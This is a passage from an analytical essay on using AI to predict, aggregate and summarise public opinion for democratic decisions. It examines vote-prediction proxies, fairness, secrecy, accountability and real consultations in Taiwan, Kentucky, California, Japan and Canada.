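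The claim that AI could be more accurate than ballots assumes that there is something for it to be accurate about. Revel and Pénigaud argue that for a whole people there isn't. They give an example with seven voters and three options:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | B | A |

Choosing the option with the most first choices makes A the winner, but B wins under the Borda count by 9 points to 8. Both rules are reasonable and start from the same complete rankings. Revel and Pénigaud add that theorists have never agreed on what the general will is. They conclude that no collective will exists apart from a procedure for producing one.

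If they are right, an AI system could still be more accurate than a ballot about what the hospital voter wants, but not about what the people as a whole want, because that question has no answer until somebody chooses a rule for combining their preferences.

Elections also depend on a choice of rule, so this doesn't show that ballots are better. The question becomes which procedure citizens have good reason to accept, rather than which is more accurate. Revel and Pénigaud worry more about a government that claims to match the public's wishes perfectly than about one that obviously fails to match them. They prefer institutions that keep a visible gap between the people and anyone who claims to speak for them. When a party governs with 40% of the vote, its opponents can plausibly say that the public disagrees with it. If citizens believed that an AI system had measured exactly what the people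 want, anyone who opposed its output would seem to be opposing the people.

Designers could reduce this danger by publishing the system's error rates and its results under several rules. The seven voters would then see that A wins under one rule and B under another, and would have to argue about which rule to use.

### Unequal accuracy as unequal voting power

Every ballot has the same weight in an ordinary count, but in a count of predicted votes, a citizen's influence depends on how accurately the system predicts her opinion. If *a* and *b* are again the system's accuracy for supporters and opponents, it records a yes with probability *a* when she supports a proposal and 1 − *b* when she opposes it. Her real opinion therefore changes the expected number of yes votes by *a* + *b* − 1. This is 1 if the system is always right, 0.8 if it is 90% accurate for both groups, 0.4 if it is 70% accurate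 for both, and 0 if it guesses at random.

Such differences can reverse a result even if the system treats supporters and opponents alike within each group:

| Group | Citizens | Real supporters | Accuracy | Predicted supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 270 | 90% | 276 |
| 2 | 400 | 240 | 70% | 216 |
| Total | 1,000 | 510 | | 492 |

The proposal has majority support but fails because people in group 2 have half as much influence as people in group 1. Researchers have found that predictions are less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, so those groups could lose influence in this way. Mainz, Sønderholm and Uhrenfeldt (2022) note in *Artificial intelligence and the secret ballot* that a person's vote is easier to infer the more stereotypical she is. Citizens with unusual combinations of views, whom party labels already represent badly, would therefore lose the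 most influence.

Officials who knew the accuracy rate for each group could correct the total by giving group 2's predicted margin twice the weight of group 1's. But the law would then have to sort citizens into groups and openly count them differently.

Elections don't give people equal influence in practice either. Only 1,703 of Aarau's 14,310 eligible residents voted on its participatory budget. Those who didn't vote had no influence, so even a prediction with 70% accuracy would have given them more. Schneier and Sanders argue that if everyone had equal access to a proxy, people who now vote less often, such as those with less money, could have a more equal say. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) reports that inaccurate predictions don't significantly change the outcome under fair voting methods, but a similar outcome doesn't show that each citizen had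 the same influence. A resident may also never find out that her proxy got her preferences wrong, whereas one who regrets not voting can vote next time.

### Consent and revocation

The United Kingdom and France already let a voter appoint another person to vote for her, and both limit how many people one proxy can act for. An AI company could act for millions of voters, so a similar limit on the share of voters that one model may represent would make sense, even if each of them had freely chosen the company's software.

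Consent also requires that a citizen have a reasonable alternative. If ballots grew to hundreds of questions a year, someone who refused a proxy would have to spend her evenings reading bills or give up most of her influence. Lavi's model assigns everyone an agent, which makes refusal harder still. A fairer default might be to let a citizen's elected representative cast her vote on any bill if she has neither voted on it nor authorised a proxy.

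A citizen who lets an AI proxy vote for her must be able to withdraw her consent before its vote is counted. If the proxy votes at midnight to close a clinic, dismissing the proxy in the morning won't reopen the clinic. The system would need a waiting period between the proxy's vote and the count, during which she could see the vote and replace it.

Schneier and Sanders suggest that proxies could also represent children, animals and future generations. None of these could appoint a proxy, and animals and people not yet born couldn't correct one. Such a proxy might draw attention to interests that legislators overlook, but adults would write its instructions, so it wouldn't have the authority that comes from consent.

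### The secret ballot

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights calls for elections by secret vote or an equivalent free procedure. Mainz and colleagues argue that AI has already weakened the secrecy of the vote. In their example, a company in the United States could buy voter registration lists, which record who voted in each election, and combine them with people's social media posts, jobs, addresses and other data. A model trained on this data could infer how a particular person had voted in, say, a referendum on same-sex marriage. An employer who believed the inference could fire her for it, just as if her ballot had been public.

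One model predicted people's choices in the 2016 US presidential election from Facebook data with 82.5% accuracy. A tool from *The Economist* and YouGov, which didn't use AI, gave a 97% chance of voting Democratic to someone with a particular set of about a dozen traits. But an accuracy of 82.5% leaves more than one vote in six wrong, and the 97% applies to an unusually predictable voter, so these figures don't show that most votes are now public. Still, a voter could suffer if an employer acted on a wrong guess about her vote.

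Mainz and colleagues think AI inference doesn't make vote buying possible, because a buyer can't be sure that the seller voted as agreed. A proxy's record of its votes would give the buyer that assurance, but the hospital voter needs to see the record to correct her proxy.

Majumdar and colleagues note that Estonia has had electronic voting since 2005. Estonia deals with a similar problem by letting people vote again. Only the last online vote counts, and a paper ballot overrides it, so someone who watches a person vote online can't be certain that the vote will count. A proxy system could likewise let the hospital voter override her proxy in private.

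That would protect her vote but not the record of her views, which might reveal more about her. Keeping the record on her device and sending only an anonymous ballot to the count would help, but it would make the system's mistakes harder for auditors to find.

### Explaining a defeat and finding someone responsible

Revel and Pénigaud argue that people can consent only to rules they understand. Anyone can understand that each ballot counts once, and knows that others can too. An LLM predicts people's preferences from what they say, using calculations that nobody can follow in this way. In the example with two groups, officials would have to tell 510 supporters that they had lost by 492 to 508. An LLM could write an equally fluent explanation for that result or the opposite one.

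Limiting what the LLM does would make the system easier to understand. The LLM could predict each person's vote and show it to her, and a simple published program could count the votes. She would then know how officials had reached the total and whether the LLM had predicted her own vote correctly, but not why it had predicted other people's votes incorrectly.

Losers may also want to hold someone responsible. Revel and Pénigaud point out that an LLM can't take moral responsibility for what it produces, while judges and elected officials can. Schneier and Sanders answer the worry that AI government would feel alien by observing that most people already leave important decisions to institutions that resemble a faceless machine, but they add that most people want to believe they can intervene when it matters, for instance by voting out the officials in charge. If proxies passed the hospital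 tax and the money disappeared, citizens might blame the software company, the agency that hired it or the minister who carried out the decision, and each could blame the others.

Ballot questions share some of this problem, since nobody can vote a referendum majority out of office. But the people who voted yes made the decision and can reconsider it. The simplest way to keep someone responsible for an AI system's output is to require a minister or parliament to adopt it as their own decision and defend it.

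### Audits that can overturn a result

Officials can recount a close election because the ballots still exist. Running a prediction model again may only repeat its mistakes, so auditors would have to ask a random sample of citizens directly. Even a sample of 10,000 couldn't confirm a predicted result of 50.5% to 49.5%.

A law could therefore require a real vote whenever the predicted result is close, for example when support is between 45% and 55%. It would also have to let the auditor cancel a result, because a government that liked the result could ignore a critical report.

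### AI polls before a real election

*The democratic ethics of artificially intelligent polling* (Cerina and Rouméas, 2025) defends a more modest use of prediction, in which pollsters use machine learning to estimate voting intentions in much finer detail than before. It argues that such polling is potentially desirable for electoral democracy, and considers objections about privacy, autonomy, tactical voting and manipulation.

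The privacy objection is that collecting, storing and publishing detailed data about voting preferences could harm people. Pollsters could partly answer this by publishing estimates only for groups large enough that no one in them could be identified, but the data they store would still be a risk.

According to the autonomy objection, polls interfere with independent judgement. A poll may lead a voter to follow the crowd, but it may also show her that a view she thought eccentric is common. She can know what other people think and still think for herself. A prediction of her own vote may influence her more, because it seems to describe who she is.

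A small-party supporter who votes tactically for her second choice, to keep out a candidate she fears, is still using her vote to get the best result she can. Tactical voting troubles some people because voters may abandon the candidate they like best. If she is going to vote tactically anyway, she is better off with an accurate poll, and a public poll at least gives everyone the same information. But tactical votes make it harder to tell from the result what people want.

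Manipulation is the most serious of the four, because somebody could bias the predictions to change how people vote. Competing pollsters can expose a misleading estimate, and the election result later shows which estimates were wrong, though possibly too late to undo the damage.

Most of these answers depend on an election taking place. Voters can ignore a poll or prove it wrong when they vote. If the poll replaced the election, a biased estimate would become the result, and there would be no later vote count to check it against.

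### Advisory and binding use

Ovadya and colleagues divide the distance between advisory use, which only informs the people who decide, and binding use into levels modelled on those for self-driving cars. The levels measure how much power an authority, such as a government or an AI company, has handed to a democratic process. For the hospital tax they might look like this:

| Level | What the process does | Hospital tax |
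|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The minister sets the rate alone |
| 1 | Informs the authority | The minister reads that most people would accept one per cent, then decides |
| 2 | Produces a decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it | A one per cent tax becomes law unless parliament blocks it |
| 3 | Produces a binding decision | A one per cent tax becomes law |
| 4 | Starts automatically under set conditions and binds the authority | A new decision on the tax follows whenever average waits exceed a year |
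| 5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes | Citizens control the conditions as well |

Before an authority commits itself further to following the results, Ovadya and colleagues would ask, for example, whether participants are representative and well informed, whether outsiders can understand the process, and whether the public knows about it and accepts it. The authority can also limit its commitment, for instance by agreeing to be bound by the results for only two years.

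Revel and Pénigaud would use AI only to advise. They think AI summaries of citizens' considered views can reveal concerns that parties and officials have overlooked, and give people something to argue about. They oppose making the output binding because citizens could neither understand nor effectively contest it, and because people who believed a system's answers were best might stop questioning them. They also warn that officials could use AI output to justify decisions they have already made, which can happen even when the output is only advisory. A minister who can choose which summaries to publish may appear to have public support without having to follow citizens' views.

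Letting parliament block a decision that would otherwise take effect (level 2) avoids some of these problems. Members who let the tax through would share responsibility for it, and those who blocked it would have to explain why. But a busy parliament might let hundreds of such decisions take effect without reading them, and the system's decisions would then be binding in practice.

People also have to accept the process. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans and more than 75% of Chinese respondents supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, compared with 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. The survey predates ChatGPT, so opinion may have changed a great deal since. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to superintelligent AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills,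 2026), published by Axios, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity should do so in many cases, and that leaders at OpenAI and Meta were speaking out against the idea. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei rejected the suggestion that he favoured surrendering free will and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Axios stood by its report. The company leaders were mainly discussing AI that makes its own judgements, but their public statements suggest that even people who build these systems see little support for letting them govern.

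### What each role could claim

A summary for officials doesn't need the authority of a vote, because the officials who read it still make the decision and answer for it. Citizens should know how officials will use what they say, and be able to see the summary. A minister could use it to find objections to a draft law before parliament votes, but she would go too far if she called it a mandate.

An adviser also doesn't change where the authority comes from, because the hospital voter still casts her own ballot and can ignore the advice. Her main concern should be secrecy, because the company that runs the adviser may know how she will vote before she has decided.

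An AI proxy that consults a citizen when its prediction is uncertain has a good claim to act for her on the questions she answers, much like a person she has appointed to vote for her. For its other votes, it has only her general permission. That might be enough for a city's minor spending decisions if she could override the proxy in private before the count. It would be a much weaker basis for choosing a government, because citizens would be using predictions to select the people who are supposed to answer to them.

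A proxy that votes without asking is like the perfect predictor, except that it makes mistakes. It would have to meet all these conditions, and even then someone who holds the procedural view would deny that its output was a vote. It could still be useful if its output were not binding. Officials could publish the proxies' predicted votes on each bill next to parliament's real ones, along with the error rates. If parliament passed a bill that the proxies had rejected by 70% to 30%, its members would have to explain why, and citizens could judge the explanation at the next election.

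## What governments have done with AI-collected opinion

As of 5 December 2026, no public authority is known to have let AI proxies cast binding votes for its citizens. Governments have instead used software to collect and sort opinions before officials or legislators decide. To judge such a case, one has to know who took part, what the software did, what the decision-makers received and what they did next.

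Much of governments' experience comes from Polis, an open-source program older than today's LLMs. Public bodies in Taiwan, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States have used it or versions of it. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, found 293 Polis conversations and analysed the voting records of 119. Half of these had fewer than about 330 participants. The largest, run by a new left-wing movement in Germany in 2018, had more than 33,000.

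### How Polis works

A Polis conversation has five steps:

1. The organiser writes some opening statements, typically about 23, and invites people to take part.
2. Each participant sees one statement at a time and chooses "agree", "disagree" or "pass". She can also submit statements of her own, of up to 140 characters, but she can't reply to anyone.
3. The organiser can approve or reject the new statements.
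4. The software places people who voted alike close together on a map and divides them into groups.
5. It reports which statements set the groups apart and which have support in all of them.

Suppose a conversation about taxis has one group of 700 people and another of 300. In the larger group, 90% support statement A, compared with 10% in the smaller group, and 60% of each group support statement B. In a simple count, A leads by 66% to 60%. Polis instead multiplies the groups' levels of support, which gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for A and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for B, so it ranks B higher. According to Revel and Pénigaud, such methods rest on the assumption that a statement represents the public if people who otherwise have little in common endorse it. This helps find common ground, but it isn't majority rule, because the smaller group counts as much as the larger one.

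Polis groups people only by their votes and doesn't interpret what they write. The hospital voter could submit "I would pay 1% more tax for shorter hospital waits, but only if the law reserves the money for hospitals", which fits the limit. People might disagree with it because they oppose the tax, the rate or the condition, but Polis would record the same vote for all of them. If somebody else submitted her idea in different words, Polis would treat it as a new statement. Organisers therefore have to spot duplicates, sort statements by topic and explain what each group has in common.

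LLMs can now do much of this work. Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, considered using them to facilitate, moderate and summarise conversations. An LLM can also process long answers, so people wouldn't have to reduce their views to one sentence. But a summary of free text depends on how the model interprets it, so it is harder to check than a count of Polis votes.

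### What the software and the organiser decide

Even without an LLM, the design of Polis affects the results, because its formula shows statements more often when people agree with them. Of two otherwise similar statements with ten votes each, one that everybody supports is 121 times as likely to be shown next as one that everybody opposes. Officials can learn as much from a unanimous no as from a unanimous yes, but the formula shows widely opposed statements to fewer people. Gelauff found by reading the source code that a bug had switched the formula off from March 2025 to July 2026, so participants in that period saw a different mix of statements.

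Polis also always sorts participants into between two and five groups, so a town whose residents largely agreed could still appear to have two camps. Each time new votes arrive, the software starts from its previous grouping, so the order in which votes arrive can affect the final groups. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations. The new groupings weren't necessarily better, but a minister who reads that the public "falls into three groups" should know that the number may partly result from how the software works.

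Organisers have at least as much influence. Across the conversations, they rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted, though the share in a typical conversation was lower. In conversations with a long list of statements, the median participant voted on only 15% of them, so two people in the same conversation may have voted on mostly different statements.

### Uber in Taiwan

The best-known use of Polis is vTaiwan, a consultation process that volunteers and the Taiwanese government set up together. According to the Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, the first test was in August 2015, on how to regulate Uber. After an online stage, the process moved to live-streamed meetings, where viewers could comment and ask questions, and then produced a draft of new rules.

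Hung (2020) reports that the government adopted most of the recommendations. Taxis no longer had to be yellow, for example, and taxis that worked through an app could pick up only passengers who had booked through it. But Polis was only one influence on the result, along with the meetings and the officials who drafted the rules.

vTaiwan's wider record is harder to assess. By its own count, which Democracy Technologies repeats, it discussed 26 issues between 2015 and 2018, and 80% of them led to decisive government action. That doesn't show how often the government did what participants wanted, or whether it would have acted anyway. Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy* gives vTaiwan about 200,000 users at its peak, roughly 1% of the population. Democracy Technologies gives the same number for its mailing list, and many people on a mailing list may never have voted on a statement.

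Only volunteers now run vTaiwan, and the government has no duty to consider its conclusions, according to Doughnut Economics Action Lab's *Taiwan's digital and participatory democracy*. vTaiwan has also begun to use LLMs. In a recent project on AI governance, described in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), ChatGPT summarised the opinion groups that Polis had found. Participants then met to discuss the five most divisive statements and voted on them again. Their views moved closer together overall, though the amount varied by statement.

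### Taiwan's assembly on AI and false information

In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry held an online assembly on how large platforms should deal with deepfakes and other false information. It used the Stanford platform from the deliberative polls on drug-resistant infections. The software again managed speaking time while citizens discussed the options in 44 groups and questioned experts. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, later called the AI "a glorified chess clock" because it didn't replace anyone's judgement.

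The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* describes its participants in unusual detail. The government sent 200,000 text messages to randomly chosen people and received 1,760 valid replies, fewer than one per hundred messages. From these it selected participants to match the population by age, gender and region, and 447 attended. About 88% had been to college, and 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with the organisers' target of 54%. The ministry weighted the answers by age, gender and region, which doesn't correct for education.

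Tang credits the participants with the ideas behind two laws, one on electronic signatures and one on fraud. "These were not my ministerial ideas," Tang said, adding that more than 85% had agreed. But the Taipei Times (2024) reported that on 7 March, two weeks before the assembly, Tang was already urging the legislature to pass the signature amendments to make impersonation harder. The Ministry of Digital Affairs claims only that the assembly's conclusions were in line with the government's draft anti-fraud law.

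The ministry followed up the discussion in April by meeting Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI about detecting AI-generated content and testing their models, and Meta and OpenAI provisionally agreed to submit theirs (Ministry of Digital Affairs). The Cabinet approved the anti-fraud bill in May, and the law took effect on 31 July. The assembly may have added useful public backing to plans that officials already had, rather than given them the idea.

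According to Tang, scam advertisements that impersonate people fell by more than 94% within a year. Scams in general remain common. The Ministry of Digital Affairs says Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, or nearly 400,000 a month. These figures measure different things, so both could be right. Even if the law caused the whole 94% fall, that would not show that the assembly was responsible for the law.

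### Bowling Green and California

In February and March 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, asked residents what they wanted for the area around its main city, Bowling Green, over the next 25 years. About 7,900 people took part through Polis, submitting nearly 4,000 statements and casting more than a million votes. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used an LLM to sort the statements by topic and summarise where people agreed.

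Each person cast about 130 votes on average, roughly four times as many as in a typical Polis conversation, but that covered only about 3% of the statements. More than 80% of voters agreed on over half of the ideas. This is encouraging in a divided country, though people voted on each idea separately and didn't have to choose between them. The results went into a plan for 2050, so it is too early to know how much of the plan officials will carry out.

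California first used its state platform, Engaged California, to ask people about rebuilding after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. Many people who lost their homes had moved away, so an online forum could reach them more easily than a town meeting. The decisions mattered most to these households, so success should be measured by how many affected households took part and which rebuilding decisions changed as a result, rather than by the share of all Californians who responded.

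The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that democratic gains from AI could remain "partial, fragile, and unevenly distributed" unless institutions do difficult work that software can't do. Its recommendations include hiring staff who understand AI and building open-source public platforms, to reduce dependence on private vendors.

### Team Mirai's election campaign

Japan's Team Mirai, a party rather than a government, used AI-collected opinion in its campaign for the February 2026 lower house election. Before the vote, its chatbot answered more than 38,000 questions about its policies and collected over 6,000 suggestions. Wichers reports in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* that many voters wanted relief from rising prices, but a significant minority doubted other parties' proposal to cut the consumption tax because they worried about the social programmes the tax funds. Team Mirai chose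 to represent this minority and won more than three million votes, almost 7% of the total.

The chatbot may have helped the party find voters whom others had neglected, though the party's leaders might have opposed the tax cut anyway. Even if each suggestion came from a different person who then voted for the party, these people would make up only about one in 500 of its voters. The rest could judge the policy on election day without having used the chatbot.

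The party published some of the chatbot's code, which revealed a list of blocked terms that limited its answers on some issues. The chatbot ran on Claude, so Anthropic's restrictions also applied. Wichers couldn't establish whether the party knew about the blocked terms. If a chatbot avoids a subject, officials could mistake the silence for a lack of public interest.

### Canada's AI-assisted summary

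Canada provides better evidence on whether an AI summary matches what people wrote. In October 2025, the government gave the public 30 days to comment on its next AI strategy. More than 11,000 people responded, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026). The government used AI to analyse the responses and published its summary in February 2026. BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* quotes the responsible ministry acknowledging that parts of the summary came directly from the AI's output. The ministry said human reviewers had checked and refined the analysis.

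*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) audited the official summaries of two topics, using 5,253 responses. The method turns each response and each summary sentence into numbers that represent its meaning, then measures how closely the summary covers each response. The first version of the study found that both summaries did worse than a random baseline and that they effectively excluded about one participant in six.

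In a revised version, Mahajan instead finds that the official summaries covered the responses better on average than random text of the same length, though the difference was statistically significant with only some of the models used to turn the text into numbers. In both versions, the summaries covered critical views worst. In the revised one, these were mainly criticism of technology in education and distrust of technology and its oversight. Sentences selected from the responses covered them better at the same length, so lack of space doesn't explain what the summaries missed.

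Low coverage doesn't prove that a summary is unfair, because a summary may reasonably give less space to a rare view and similarity of meaning is only a rough measure of whether it represents someone. But the people whose views the government's summary covered least were often critics of technology, and the government was using it to prepare an AI strategy. An official who read only the summary could underestimate the opposition. The overall result changed between versions of the audit, so governments should be wary of approving a summary based on a single score.

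### Who takes part

The table compares participation with voting as a share of the whole population, including children.

| Exercise | Participants | Share of population | Share who voted in a recent election |
|---|---|---|---|
| vTaiwan | up to about 200,000 over several years | up to 1% | 60% (Taiwan, 2024) |
| Taiwan's 2024 assembly | 447 | 0.002% | 60% (Taiwan, 2024) |
| Bowling Green | about 7,900 | 5% to 6% of the county | 45% (Kentucky, 2024) |
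| Canada's AI consultation | more than 11,000 | 0.03% | 47% (Canada, 2025) |

Bowling Green did very well for a consultation, but its participation rate was still only about an eighth of the turnout in a presidential election. The number of participants alone doesn't show whose views it represented, because a true random sample of 447 people would be a better guide to public opinion than 7,900 volunteers with unusual views. Taiwan's assembly had some of the advantage of random sampling, but lost part of it because most people ignored the text message.

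Consultations miss people who are short of time or unused to computers, and also some who stay away on principle. In November 2025, Canadian civil society and human rights groups protested against the government's approach to the consultation in an open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy* (2025). If critics refuse to take part, even an accurate summary of the responses will understate their numbers.

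Neither voters nor Polis participants are a random sample of the public. But an election asks every registered voter at the same time, and people know the result will count. Most Polis participants give the process much less attention. About nine in ten took part only once, for a median of around four minutes.

One remedy is to let volunteers suggest ideas and a random sample judge them. An organised group can then put an idea on the agenda but can't make it look more popular than it is by turning up in large numbers. Austria did something similar in 2022, when more than 5,000 people joined five Polis conversations that provided material for a national climate assembly.

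### Whether anyone acts on the results

Reboot Democracy's standards for AI-assisted listening require a clear connection between what a government hears and what it decides, as well as the safeguards for accuracy and challenge described earlier. Polis does well on traceability because organisers can publish every vote without names, as they did in the conversations Gelauff analysed. It does less well at letting people challenge the result, because people don't learn that an organiser has rejected their statement.

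The link between consultations and decisions is often the weakest part of the process. Noveck argues in *Democracy has a listening problem. These AI tools could actually help* that institutions have designed consultations more as public relations than as a way to share power. AI could make this worse by making consultations so cheap that a government can hold them on everything and act on none. Even officials who take the results seriously may not know what difference the results make. In SayIt's *Conversation with UK Policy Lab and TPX* (2024), a British government team that had been using such methods told Taiwanese officials that it had started to ask "how, if at all" the methods improved policy.

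A government could easily show how a consultation connects to a decision. Before the consultation opens, it could say what will be decided, by whom and when. Afterwards, the person who made the decision could reply publicly to each main recommendation and give reasons for any refusal. The hospital voter would then know whether the minister had rejected her condition about reserving the money or had never seen it.

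### Comparing the results with a vote

The Uber rules are the best evidence here that such a process can do something a ballot question can't, because participants helped work out the terms instead of accepting or rejecting someone else's. Taiwan's 2024 assembly shows less of an advantage on most questions. Among participants, 90% supported large fines for platforms that misuse AI in harmful ways before the discussion and 86% afterwards, so a ballot question would have passed either way.

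On one question, support for requiring platforms to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data fell from 83% to 56% after discussion. A quick poll would therefore have greatly overstated support among people who had heard the arguments. The assembly had no comparison group that answered twice without a discussion, but ordinary changes of mind would rarely produce such a large shift in one direction. The citizens and experts who did the talking deserve most of the credit, since the AI only managed the meeting.

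None of these governments put the same question to the public in both ways, so the cases can't show which method people would prefer or which would lead to better decisions. A region could test this on a decision that many similar towns face, such as how to spend a fixed sum on local transport. Half the towns, chosen at random, would vote on options written by officials. The others would first use AI to collect residents' views and draft the options, then hold the same kind of vote. A year later, researchers could ask a random sample in every town, including people who hadn't taken part, whether they were satisfied with the result and whether they thought the process was fair.
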